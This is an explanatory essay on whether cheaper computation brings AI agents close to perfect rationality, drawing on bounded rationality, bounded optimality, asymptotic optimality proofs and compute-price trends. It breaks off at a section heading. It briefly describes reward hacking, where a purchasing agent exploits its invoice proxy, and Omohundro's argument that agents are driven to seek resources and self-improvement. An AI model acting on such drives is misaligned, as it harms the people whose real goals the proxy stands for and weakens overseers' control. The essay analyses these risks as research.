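# Does cheaper computation free AI agents from their limits when tasks and environments grow harder too?

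## What limits an AI system, and why cheaper computation matters

An AI agent is a program that reads a situation, works out which action would serve its goal, and takes it. Working this out requires computation, which takes time and money. Outside trivial settings, no agent can do enough computation to find the best action, so every real agent settles for one that its machine can find in the time available. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Some people who study the risks of AI expect this to free agents from the limit, while others expect the agents' tasks and surroundings to grow harder at a similar pace.

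Most of the terms in this dispute come from economics and early AI research, and one example can illustrate them. Suppose a factory gives an agent one hour to order forty parts. Ten suppliers offer each part, at different prices and with different records of on-time delivery. If the orders were independent, the agent could pick the best supplier for each part, which takes four hundred comparisons. But if suppliers discount combined orders and share delivery trucks, the value of each choice depends on the others, and the agent has to choose among 10^40 possible plans.

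### Perfect and bounded rationality

Perfect rationality means always choosing the action with the highest expected utility, as if computation took no resources or time. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.9, and an on-time delivery is worth 100 to the factory and a late one 20, the order has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. A cheaper supplier who is on time with probability 0.7, with outcomes worth 120 and 40, has an expected utility of 96, so a perfectly rational agent prefers it. The agent compares all 10^40 plans this way and has the answer the moment the hour begins.

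No machine can do that by checking the plans one at a time. At a trillion plans a second, the check would take 10^28 seconds, over twenty billion times the age of the universe. A machine ten times faster would let the factory add only one more part for the same wait. Clever methods skip most of the plans, so the raw count overstates the difficulty, but nobody knows a method that removes it from every problem of this kind. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives chess as an example of the same trouble. A program that searches until it has found the right move will find it, but may take 10^50 times too long.

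An agent can lack information as well as computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational person of economic theory as having complete information about the options and perfect foresight of their consequences. Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent only does the best it can with the information it has. Their definition is more useful here because it separates limits on information from limits on computation. A faster processor lets the purchasing agent compare more plans, but the agent still won't know that a supplier's owner is about to close the business unless the answer is already somewhere in its data. Economists call a limit a binding constraint when it changes what an agent does, so that loosening it would improve the result. For the forty parts, the binding constraint might be computation, or it might be missing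 information that someone could get with a phone call.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the term bounded rationality in the 1950s for choice by agents whose information, time and computing power are limited. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he used the travelling salesman's problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, to argue that theorists should study good procedures for finding good solutions instead of describing a best solution that nobody can compute. He thought that computers would "enlarge a little bit" the range of problems that people could handle. Some of his judgements about machines are out of date, such as his rating of every Class A chess player (a strong amateur) above any program of the time, but his argument about the travelling salesman's problem does not depend on them.

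Simon described two options for a decision maker in the purchasing agent's position. The agent can simplify the problem until the best answer is computable, for instance by ignoring the combined discounts. Or it can keep the discounts and search for a satisfactory plan rather than the best one. Simon called both satisficing, though the word now usually refers to the second, in which the agent searches until it finds an option that is good enough and then stops. The standard an option must meet is called the aspiration level. Suppose the agent's aspiration level is a total five per cent below last year's bill, with every part delivered by Monday. If it finds a plan that meets this level at twenty past four, it places the orders and leaves the remaining forty minutes unused.

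Whether cheaper computation leads an agent to search past a good-enough option depends on why it stops there. Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote of people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". An agent with that limitation might keep searching if computation became cheaper. But designers also set thresholds on purpose. Machine-learning engineers often pick one measure to optimize, such as accuracy, and require only that the others, such as running time, reach an acceptable level. More computation does not by itself raise those thresholds.

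Cost is another reason for an agent to stop computing. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory of perfect rationality, this person should compute the digit even if doing so costs more than the prize, whereas a sensible bettor would guess. If the calculation costs only a cent, the same bettor should calculate, so in this case cheaper computation moves the choice toward the one that perfect rationality prescribes.

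Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. Bounded optimality means running the program that does best in a given environment among all the programs that a given machine can run. The standard applies to the program as a whole, and a single poor decision does not count against it. For the factory the bounded-optimal program might spend fifty of its sixty minutes on the five most expensive parts and reorder the rest from last year's suppliers. Some of those cheap parts will then cost more than they needed to, and the program can still be the best one available for that computer and that deadline. On a faster computer a different program may be best. (Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality, or ABO, which forgives a program for needing a machine that is faster by some constant factor.)

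### What gets cheaper

"Cheaper computation" covers several trends that move at different speeds, the plainest of which is in hardware. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI puts the growth at only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then at roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, so the gain on any actual job may differ.

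Algorithms have improved faster than chips. A better algorithm gets the same result with fewer operations, for example because a small model has learned from a large one or because only part of a network runs for each piece of text. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which therefore sell at thin margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware factor in this calculation at about 1.3 a year. Epoch AI's more recent hardware figure is higher, which would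 make the algorithms' share a little smaller. The rates also varied widely by score, and on the science test the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Customers see both trends in the price per token. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the purchasing agent ran on that model, read two million tokens of catalogues and quotations, and wrote 300,000 tokens as it worked, the hour would cost the factory $7.

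Estimates of how fast such prices fall depend heavily on the method used. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched about 21,000 posted prices to a scale of model capability and found that the price per token, at constant quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Prices of models already on sale barely changed; the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold depending on the test and the score.

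These figures conflict less than they seem to. Zhu averages over the whole market and uses list prices, which leave out discounts. The larger figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is closer to what a buyer gets by switching models at every opportunity. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and a newer model may use many more for the same job. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per task, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's study. It is clear enough that prices are falling, at least for a fixed level of performance, but anyone who relies on a particular rate should specify which price it measures.

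A developer can spend cheap computation on both training and inference. Training makes the model before anyone uses it, so the developer can spread its cost over every later use. Inference, also called test-time computation, is the computation spent while the agent acts, and its cost recurs with each task. In the factory's case, training determines what the agent knows about contracts and how well it judges a supplier's record at a glance, while inference lets it compare plans before five o'clock. In terms of bounded optimality, training searches for a better program and inference runs it.

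More training and more thinking can substitute for each other up to a point. According to an essay from Epoch AI, when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But reinforcement learning also makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of thinking, largely because the model learns to make use of longer stretches of work.

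### Why the limits matter for safety

The factory cannot write down everything it wants from a supplier, so it scores the agent on something it can measure, such as the total on the parts invoices. This score is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the factory wants. Raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for is called proxy exploitation, reward hacking or Goodharting. A modest search for low invoices will mostly find efficient suppliers, but a much more thorough search may find one that skips its safety tests, or one that moves its charges onto a freight bill that another department pays.

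Some arguments for AI catastrophe apply this pattern on a far larger scale. In them, an agent pushes a flawed goal to its extreme, and the result leaves out most of what people care about. One reassurance is that real agents are too limited to go that far, because they search only a small part of the possibilities and stop early. A common objection is that these limits are temporary, since the same money buys more search every year. The reply is that the world grows harder too, partly because other people and agents also have cheaper computation.

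Much of the disagreement persists because people treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether cheaper computation shrinks the gap to the optimum on a fixed task, where the forty parts, the suppliers, the prices and the hour all stay the same. The gap is the difference between what the agent achieves and the best achievable on that task. If the agent's plan costs 8% more than the best plan this year and 3% more next year (both numbers are invented), the gap has shrunk. The falling price of a fixed test score is roughly this kind of evidence, because the test questions stay the same.

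However, employers rarely keep a task fixed. A factory whose agent handles forty parts well may give it four thousand, in twelve countries, with exchange rates to consider. This raises the environment's complexity, meaning the amount of computation needed to act well in it, and the gap may return to 8% even while the agent saves the factory far more money than before. Results on fixed tests therefore cannot show whether the gap shrinks on the tasks that agents are actually given. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of achieving a fixed score was falling, the cost of running the most capable models rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks.

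Agents can also be compared with people and with rivals, which doesn't require an optimum. If a human buyer's plan costs 15% more than the best possible plan, an agent whose plan costs 8% more already beats the human. If a competing factory then rents the same agent, the first factory loses its lead, although both now buy better than before. Simon pointed out that where a few firms share a market, each firm's best choice depends on what the others choose, so even the meaning of "best" becomes unclear. An agent's gap from the optimum could therefore shrink on the frozen task and stay the same on the tasks it actually gets, while its lead over human buyers keeps growing.

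Some argue that cheaper computation will bring agents ever closer to fully maximizing their goals, so their present limits offer only temporary protection. Those who build on Simon's account reply that tasks and the world grow harder at the same time, so agents will remain bounded however much computation they can buy. Others hold that agents' closeness to the optimum matters little compared with the size of their advantage over people and rivals.

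## The case that cheaper computation brings agents close to full maximization

The argument that agents will approach full maximization starts from their designers' incentives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 apiece, while the rockets they shoot down often cost a few hundred dollars, and some would land harmlessly in a field. The control software has to weigh the likely harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it, and choose among rockets when several arrive at once. Mistakes can kill people, so the designers want the software's choices to be as close as possible to those that maximize expected utility.

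Omohundro expects the designers of other important systems to want full maximization too. He argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently, and he adds in his slides that irrational agents are exploitable. If designers already want full maximization and the price of computation holds them back, a lower price should bring their systems closer to it.

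### The price of a rational action

Omohundro writes the ideal as a formula. An agent runs for N time steps. At each step it receives one of S possible sensations and takes one of A possible actions. A utility function U assigns a value to every complete sequence of sensations, and a probability distribution P gives the chance of each sequence under any series of actions. At each step, the rational action is the one that maximizes

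∑ U(s_1, …, s_N) · P(s_1, …, s_N | a_1, …, a_N),

where the sum covers every way the remaining sensations could turn out, and the agent chooses its later actions by the same rule.

A straightforward computation of this takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N steps. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent sees each morning whether the price of steel is high or low, and then either buys or waits, so that S = 2 and A = 2. Over three days there are 8 possible series of prices and 8 possible series of actions. That makes 64 pairs, each three days long, or 192 steps. Twenty days would take about 22 trillion steps. With ten price levels and ten order sizes, twenty days would take 2 × 10^41 steps.

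Each extra day multiplies the work by slightly more than S × A. Epoch AI reports that hardware performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate, a fixed budget would cover one more day of the two-price problem about every three and a half years, and one more day of the ten-price problem every eleven years or more. Better algorithms avoid much of this work, but Omohundro accepts that in most environments the full calculation takes too much computation and real systems have to approximate it, so his case depends on how good the approximations become.

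### Omohundro's ladder

Omohundro defines "rationally shaped" systems as those that come as close to fully rational action as their computing resources allow. Something outside the system shapes it, as evolution shapes organisms, markets shape companies, and researchers shape AI systems. In Omohundro's model, an ideally rational shaper picks the system with the highest expected utility from all those that fit certain limits on time and memory. The chosen system does not have to calculate any utilities itself. It can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state according to what it senses and acts according to its state. This is nearly the same idea as bounded optimality, with the shaper in the role of the programmer.

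As the resources grow, the best design changes, and Omohundro arranges the designs in a sequence. If food always lies to the left, a system that always moves left is optimal. If the food moves around, the system needs a stimulus and a response, so that it senses the direction of the food and goes that way. His biological example of a simple system is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with 4,377 genes. A gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds needs simple learning, because the best strategy is to try both for a while and then stay with the one that seems better. The next steps are episodic memory, then deliberation, in which the system searches through models of its world, and then meta-reasoning, which includes decisions about how to spend time and what to delegate. The last two steps are self-improvement and full rationality.

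Omohundro conjectures that minds that keep improving themselves end up close to the best mind their computing resources allow. A mind that is optimal for its resources is bounded-optimal, but it could still be far from perfectly rational if those resources are small. It can reach full maximization only if its resources grow.

Omohundro writes that weak systems may at first be unable to act fully on their motivations, but they will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. One of his examples is a chess robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. More resources would let it play more and better chess, so it will seek them. If this is right, weakness is a poor safeguard, and designers should keep harmful motivations out of a system even while it cannot act on them. However, the robot always has another game to win, and a bounded agent with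 a goal it can finish may behave differently. The slides also present resource-seeking as a theorem about rational systems, which assumes, among other things, that the mind is outside its environment. A real program runs on a computer inside its environment, so the theorem does not apply to it without further argument.

Omohundro also qualifies this argument. His slides chart utility against computational resources for a simple environment and a complex one, and both charts include the cost of the resources. He suggests ranking tasks by the time and memory that the simplest optimal agent for each task would need. For the food on the left, the simplest agent on the ladder already maximizes utility fully, and any further computing power is wasted. Another task may need an agent several rungs higher. The same computer can therefore be optimal in one environment and far from optimal in another.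 The ladder leads to full rationality if the environment stays the same while the computer improves, but it gives no reason to expect the environment to stay the same.

### Why a faster machine cannot do worse on a fixed task

The most secure part of the case is a short proof from Russell and Subramanian's definitions. They define an agent function as a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations, and Feasible(M) as the set of agent functions that some program can carry out on time on a machine M. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, and a bounded-optimal agent has the best one in Feasible(M).

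Every agent function that is feasible on M is also feasible on a faster machine that can run all the same programs and pause when necessary to act at the same moments as M. The faster machine's set of feasible functions therefore contains M's, so its best function is at least as good as M's best in the same environment. This means that in a fixed environment, the best attainable result never falls as machines get faster.

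Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules. Rule 1 takes two seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, rule 2 takes five seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, and rule 3 takes seven seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program runs the best rule that finishes in time. With four seconds available, only rule 1 finishes, so the agent's expected reward is 0.2. On a machine twice as fast, rule 3 finishes in three and a half seconds, and the expected reward rises to 0.7. Further speed doesn't increase it, because the agent has no better rule to run.

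Something similar happens when time costs money. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program then runs the single rule whose quality, minus the cost of its running time, is highest. Suppose a quick comparison of suppliers saves the factory $60 and takes ten minutes, while a thorough one saves $70 and takes fifty. If each minute costs a dollar, the quick comparison nets $50 and the thorough one $20. At ten cents a minute, the quick comparison nets $59 and the thorough one $65, so the agent should now choose the thorough one.

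For some tasks, enough computation would make an agent perfectly rational. If a task has known probabilities, a known last step, and a finite number of possible observations, then it has a finite number of possible histories, and a large enough machine could store the best action for each history and look it up. For the steel buyer with ten price levels and twenty days, the table would have about 10^20 entries. A machine that could hold this table and consult it in time would choose the best action every day. Those who expect convergence are therefore right in principle about fixed, finite tasks, and the open question is how large a machine such tasks require.

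The proof concerns the best program a machine could run, which may not be the one its owner has, so a fast computer with a bad program can do worse than a slow one with a good program. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. It could hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about twenty million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected tournament results, but nobody knows which. In their simulation of a machine that reads zip codes on letters, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at six letters a minute, with no extra computing power.

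The environment also has to stay fixed, and it may not if it contains other agents whose computers are improving. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. When players without limits play a known number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is an automaton with few enough internal states for the number of rounds. More memory for both players can therefore leave both worse off. This does not contradict the proof, because each player's environment includes the other player and so changes when the other gains memory.

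### What asymptotic bounded optimality means

Russell and Subramanian borrowed the "asymptotic" in asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) from the study of algorithms. In that field, whether running time grows with the square of the input size or more slowly matters much more than a constant factor, because the constant can depend on details of the machine. ABO is a much more modest idea than a theorem that agents approach perfect rationality, though a reader might take it for one because "asymptotic" in mathematics often describes something that approaches a limit.

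Let n be the complexity of an environment, such as the number of cities on a travelling salesman's list. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is ABO, in the worst-case sense, if there is a constant k and a threshold n0 such that, for every other program l′ and every n greater than n0,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. Suppose that k is 3 and n0 is 100. Then with 101 cities or more, the program on the tripled machine does at least as well in its worst case as any program on the original machine does in its own worst case. For shorter lists the definition requires nothing. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

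Both sides of the inequality describe programs on machines of finite speed at the same level of complexity, n, and neither side describes a perfectly rational agent. If perfect choices would earn 100 at some level of complexity, and the best program on the original machine earns 30, a program that earns 30 on the faster machine passes the test despite falling 70 short of perfect. The definition also doesn't require this gap to shrink as n grows or as machines speed up.

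Their Theorem 8 shows how far an ABO program can be from the ideal. It covers classical problems, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a right answer earns more the sooner it comes. For these problems, a program is ABO exactly when it is optimal in the ordinary sense of computer science, meaning that on large inputs its worst running time is at most some constant multiple of any other program's. If every program needs at least 2^n steps to solve a problem, a program that takes 3 × 2^n steps is ABO with k = 3. When n is 100, that program would need about 120 billion years at a trillion steps a second, while a perfectly rational agent would have the answer at once.

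ABO has a practical use that does help the case for cheap computation. Designers often do not know how much time an agent will have. Russell and Subramanian constructed a universal program that is ABO under any of a wide family of time pressures. It first runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on. When the deadline comes, it acts on the best result it has. (If the reward instead falls on a known schedule, the program has no deadline to tell it when to stop, so it needs an aspiration level, much as Simon's satisficing agent does.)

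With the three rules from before, no rule finishes within one second, rule 1 is best for two or four seconds, and rule 3 is best for eight. The universal program therefore runs rule 1 twice and then rule 3. Russell and Subramanian compare it with a program built for a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A best program for that case runs rule 1 and then rule 2, finishing them after two and seven seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program first finishes rule 1 after half a second and finishes rule 3 after two and three-quarter seconds. At every moment, its result is at least as good as the specialized program's.

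The factor of four comes from the doubling. Runs of one, two, four and eight seconds take fifteen seconds altogether. If the deadline falls just before the end, the longest completed run is the four-second one, a little over a quarter of the time spent. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes such factors as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions. No schedule can guarantee a better factor than four, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), and under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it. At Epoch AI's hardware rate, a buyer makes up a factor of four in about three and a half years. Falling prices can readily offset a constant factor like this one, but computation that doubles with every added part or day is much harder to offset.

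We can also use the rules' running times and rewards to bring the ideal agent back into the comparison. The table gives the expected reward when the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within a ten-second period.

| Program | Machine | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, then rule 2 (a best program) | Original | 0.25 |
| Universal program | Four times faster | 0.55 |
| A best program for the faster machine | Four times faster | 0.58 |
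| Result of rule 3, with no delay | Ideal | 0.70 |

The guarantee for the universal program covers only the comparison between 0.55 and 0.25. The gap to 0.70 shrank from 0.45 to 0.15 because the machine got faster while the rules stayed the same. Russell and Subramanian note that in this simple model, the quality of a rule's result depends on how long the rule runs, not on how complex the input is. If harder inputs made every rule take four times as long, the best program on the faster machine would fall back to 0.25 and the universal program to 0.16.

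Russell and Subramanian speculate that ABO designs stay stable over fairly wide variations in machine speed and environmental complexity, provided the machine is neither too small nor too powerful. If it is too small, a slight change in speed can change the best design. If it is too powerful, it can compute the classically optimal decision, so the agent has reached full maximization for all practical purposes. But the power this requires depends on the task, and a computer that can find the optimal decision for forty parts may be unable to do so for four thousand.

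This account differs from Omohundro's, in which growing resources keep changing the agent's design. Both could be right if each stage in his sequence covers a wide range of machines. Neither is proven, and neither specifies how fast an agent would reach full maximization.

### What computation cannot tell an agent

The arguments so far assume that the agent knows how its environment works, or at least how likely each possibility is. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn this by acting. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that when the environment and the goal are known, the optimal policy is easy to construct if we ignore the computation required. They ask whether an agent that begins with no knowledge could learn to act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could generate.

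Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of success. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap between the future value of its policy and that of the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average gap has to shrink to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough. They proved that no agent meets the strong version for any computable discount function, the rule that sets how much less later rewards count.

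The proof uses an agent with two actions, up and down. In one environment, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0. To become optimal there, the agent must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches. A second environment is identical until that point, but from then on, choosing down enough times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for every further choice of down. The agent never does this, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment. It keeps collecting at most ½ a step, while always choosing down is worth at least ¾. A faster processor would not help the agent, because its observations are the same in both environments.

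Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) later narrowed this result in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, where they pointed out that the proof covers only deterministic agents. An agent that acts partly at random can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so it explores less and less often but never stops. They designed an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, and proved that it meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it does not become more and more farsighted over time. But no computer, however fast, can run Inq exactly, and they add that no policy a computer can run meets the strong standard across all computable environments.

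Another proof by Lattimore and Hutter shows why computers face this limit. For any deterministic policy that a computer can run, an environment can run the same program to predict the agent's next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never receives any reward, although 1 was available at every step, so it fails even the weak standard. A better computer allows a more complicated policy, but a slightly more complicated environment can defeat that policy in the same way.

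How much this matters outside mathematics depends on how hostile the world is. Lattimore and Hutter do not think the world is generally adversarial in this way, but they warn that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the result could be "a complexity arms race without bound". For example, a factory's suppliers do not usually simulate its purchasing software to defeat it, but a competitor in a bidding war might.

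Learning becomes much easier when the agent can rule out most environments in advance. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) gave an agent a finite list of deterministic environments that included the true one. The agent assumes it is in whichever environment on the list offers the highest reward, and acts accordingly until an observation contradicts this. Then it crosses that environment off and picks again. After some finite time, it acts optimally at every step.

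Sunehag and Hutter also give an upper limit on the number of steps on which the agent does badly. For a list of a thousand environments, and an agent that counts each step's reward as 10% less than the one before, their formula allows about 23,000 steps on which the agent falls short of the best value by more than a tenth of the maximum. For a list of a million, it allows 23 million. These steps are actions in the world, so a faster processor shortens them only where the world can respond faster, as a simulation can. It doesn't shorten the month a purchasing agent has to wait to see whether a supplier delivers on time.

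An agent can also have good reason to stop learning before it knows the truth. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and a doubtful one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially sees a one-half chance that the doubtful action will never give a reward and a one-quarter chance that it gives one from the start. It discounts each later step by a tenth. Trying the doubtful action at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the safe action. But if the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the action will never give a reward at 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should take the safe action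 from then on.

If the doubtful action does start giving reward at step 150, this agent will collect half of the available reward forever. Yet it is still perfectly rational, because perfect rationality requires only the best choice given the agent's information. Unlimited computation could therefore make an agent perfectly rational and still leave it with much less reward than it could have had.

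Forcing the agent to keep exploring can destroy or incapacitate it. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal keeps trying everything. If one of the things it can try would destroy it, then with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or left permanently unable to reach that outcome, which they count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to receive near-maximal rewards forever. This standard of optimality is also weak, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in a trap it cannot leave counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

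### What convergence would require

Cheaper computation can bring an agent arbitrarily close to the optimum only if the agent's computing budget outgrows the demands of its tasks. If prices keep falling, this eventually happens for a fixed, finite task. If tasks grow too, the outcome depends on how quickly difficulty rises as prices fall. Doubling the budget lets an agent handle one more part if each added part doubles the work, but 41% more parts if the work grows with the square of their number. The big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always far larger than any agent in it, implies that the budget never catches up.

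Someone would also have to find programs that make good use of the extra capacity. Omohundro's argument about incentives is persuasive, since the designers of a missile defence system will keep looking for better software as long as it saves lives. But the incentive weakens near the optimum. A factory that already buys its parts within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost will pay for a better program only if the program and its computation cost less than the 0.1% it could still save.

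Lastly, the agent would have to learn what it needs to know without taking too long or doing lasting damage. This is realistic when there are few possible environments, feedback comes quickly, and the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that practises in an accurate simulator has all of these advantages, and cheaper computation gives it more practice. But when an agent negotiates with a new supplier, it has only one relationship to learn from and can damage it by experimenting.

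## The reply that the environment outgrows the agent

Cheaper computation cannot make an agent optimal if the world gets harder as fast as computation gets cheaper. People who make this reply often cite Herbert Simon, although his texts support only part of it. The rest comes from reinforcement learning researchers, who argue that the world will always be much larger than any agent in it.

"Larger" here means that describing the state of the world takes more information than an agent can store and process. This is a different measure from how much computation the agent needs to act well. The distances between a hundred cities fit on a few sheets of paper, yet the shortest route through all the cities is hard to find. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking any of the roughly 10^27 molecules in the air. A larger world is therefore not always harder to act well in, and much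 of the argument depends on when it is.

### Simon's scissors

In "Invariants of Human Behavior" (1990), Simon compared the forces that shape rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of task environments and the other is the actor's computational capabilities. To explain what the factory's purchasing agent does, we have to know both how suppliers set their prices and how fast the agent's computer runs.

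Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's use of this image: the adaptive version, for which Simon is best known, one driven by the agent's cognitive limits, and one driven by the environment. If the agent's limits explain most of its behaviour, loosening them with a faster computer should change that behaviour a great deal, but it may change very little if the environment is the main explanation.

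The environment can also make a task easier. Miłkowski, in *Models of Environment*, recalls Simon's story of an ant that uses its surroundings to find its way more easily. He adds that an agent's inner architecture matters in Simon's work because it limits how far the agent can adapt and because it stays the same across environments. The owners of AI agents can replace that architecture whenever a better model comes out, so we can't tell from Simon's scissors image alone what happens as agents keep improving.

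In his 1976 essay, Simon calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. His example of substantive rationality is choosing the lowest-cost diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. A standard algorithm solves this problem exactly, so computers could by then find the substantively rational choice. But he wrote that the number of combinations in the travelling salesman's problem "outraces the capacities of computers, present and prospective".

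That is a forecast about future computers, but the growth it describes comes from the size of the problem. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the number of possible routes by 20, just as it did in 1976. Simon did not claim in the essay that the world adds cities as computers improve, and the scissors image does not imply it. He also wrote that there is "no logical reason" why people must be unable to find the best solution to most real problems. He considered it an observed fact about the world's complexity and people's modest abilities.

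Simon came closest to the later claim near the end of the essay, where he observed that firms with new mathematical tools make different decisions from before. He also held that a firm's best choice can depend on its rivals' choices. Together, these points imply that better tools for every firm change the problem each of them faces, but Simon did not draw this conclusion. He used the first point to argue that economists cannot deduce behaviour from a few fixed premises. As an example of improvement, he noted that American firms had been holding smaller inventories, which he attributed largely to better theory and computing.

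### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented the big world hypothesis in a talk in March 2023. According to a summary by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) even with unlimited data. Javed proposed using algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning. He also showed that some algorithms that work well when an agent has spare capacity can fail when it does not.

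Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, developed the hypothesis in a short 2024 paper. They expected the world to stay larger than the agent even as computers improve, because better sensors give the agent more data to process and the world contains other agents whose computing power also grows.

Richer sensing can widen an agent's gap to the optimum by raising the optimum, even when the agent performs no worse. Suppose the factory gets cameras at every supplier's loading dock. An agent that ignores the footage buys as well as it did before, but a perfectly rational agent would use it to predict late deliveries and buy better.

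If a thousand equally powerful agents share a world, that world contains at least a thousand times as much computation as any one of them. If all their computers double in speed, the ratio is still at least a thousand to one. If only one agent gets a faster computer, the ratio shrinks for that agent. The ratio matters only to the extent that the other agents' decisions affect the task, as a rival bidder's would.

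In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed put the hypothesis more strongly. Javed called the world "infinitely big". Sutton said it is obviously far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents, so nothing an agent does can be called optimal. He said an agent has to rely on severe approximations, tuned to the part of the world it is in, and must keep changing them as it moves. He criticized large language models because their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, stay fixed while people use them. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

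Sutton and Javed accept the convergence argument's premise that computation will keep getting cheaper, but they reject its conclusion. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" urged AI researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computation. In the interview, he and Javed set a target of a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed thought possible in five to ten years. Sutton estimated that a doubling every 18 months would bring a hundredfold improvement in ten years.

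Sutton also said that the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it "microscopic". One of the interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. This is a strong objection, because a simulator can leave out a great deal and still capture enough to produce a good driver. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator, compare it with real roads and correct it. Those engineers had to discover which parts of the world mattered, and he wants agents to do that themselves. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road.

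A world that stays large also affects how an agent should use cheaper computation. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) points out that a long-lived agent may get more and cheaper computation during its lifetime. If its way of computing is fixed, it may use those resources badly as it meets new parts of the world. It therefore has to adapt to changes in both its computing resources and its surroundings.

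### An agent inside its own world

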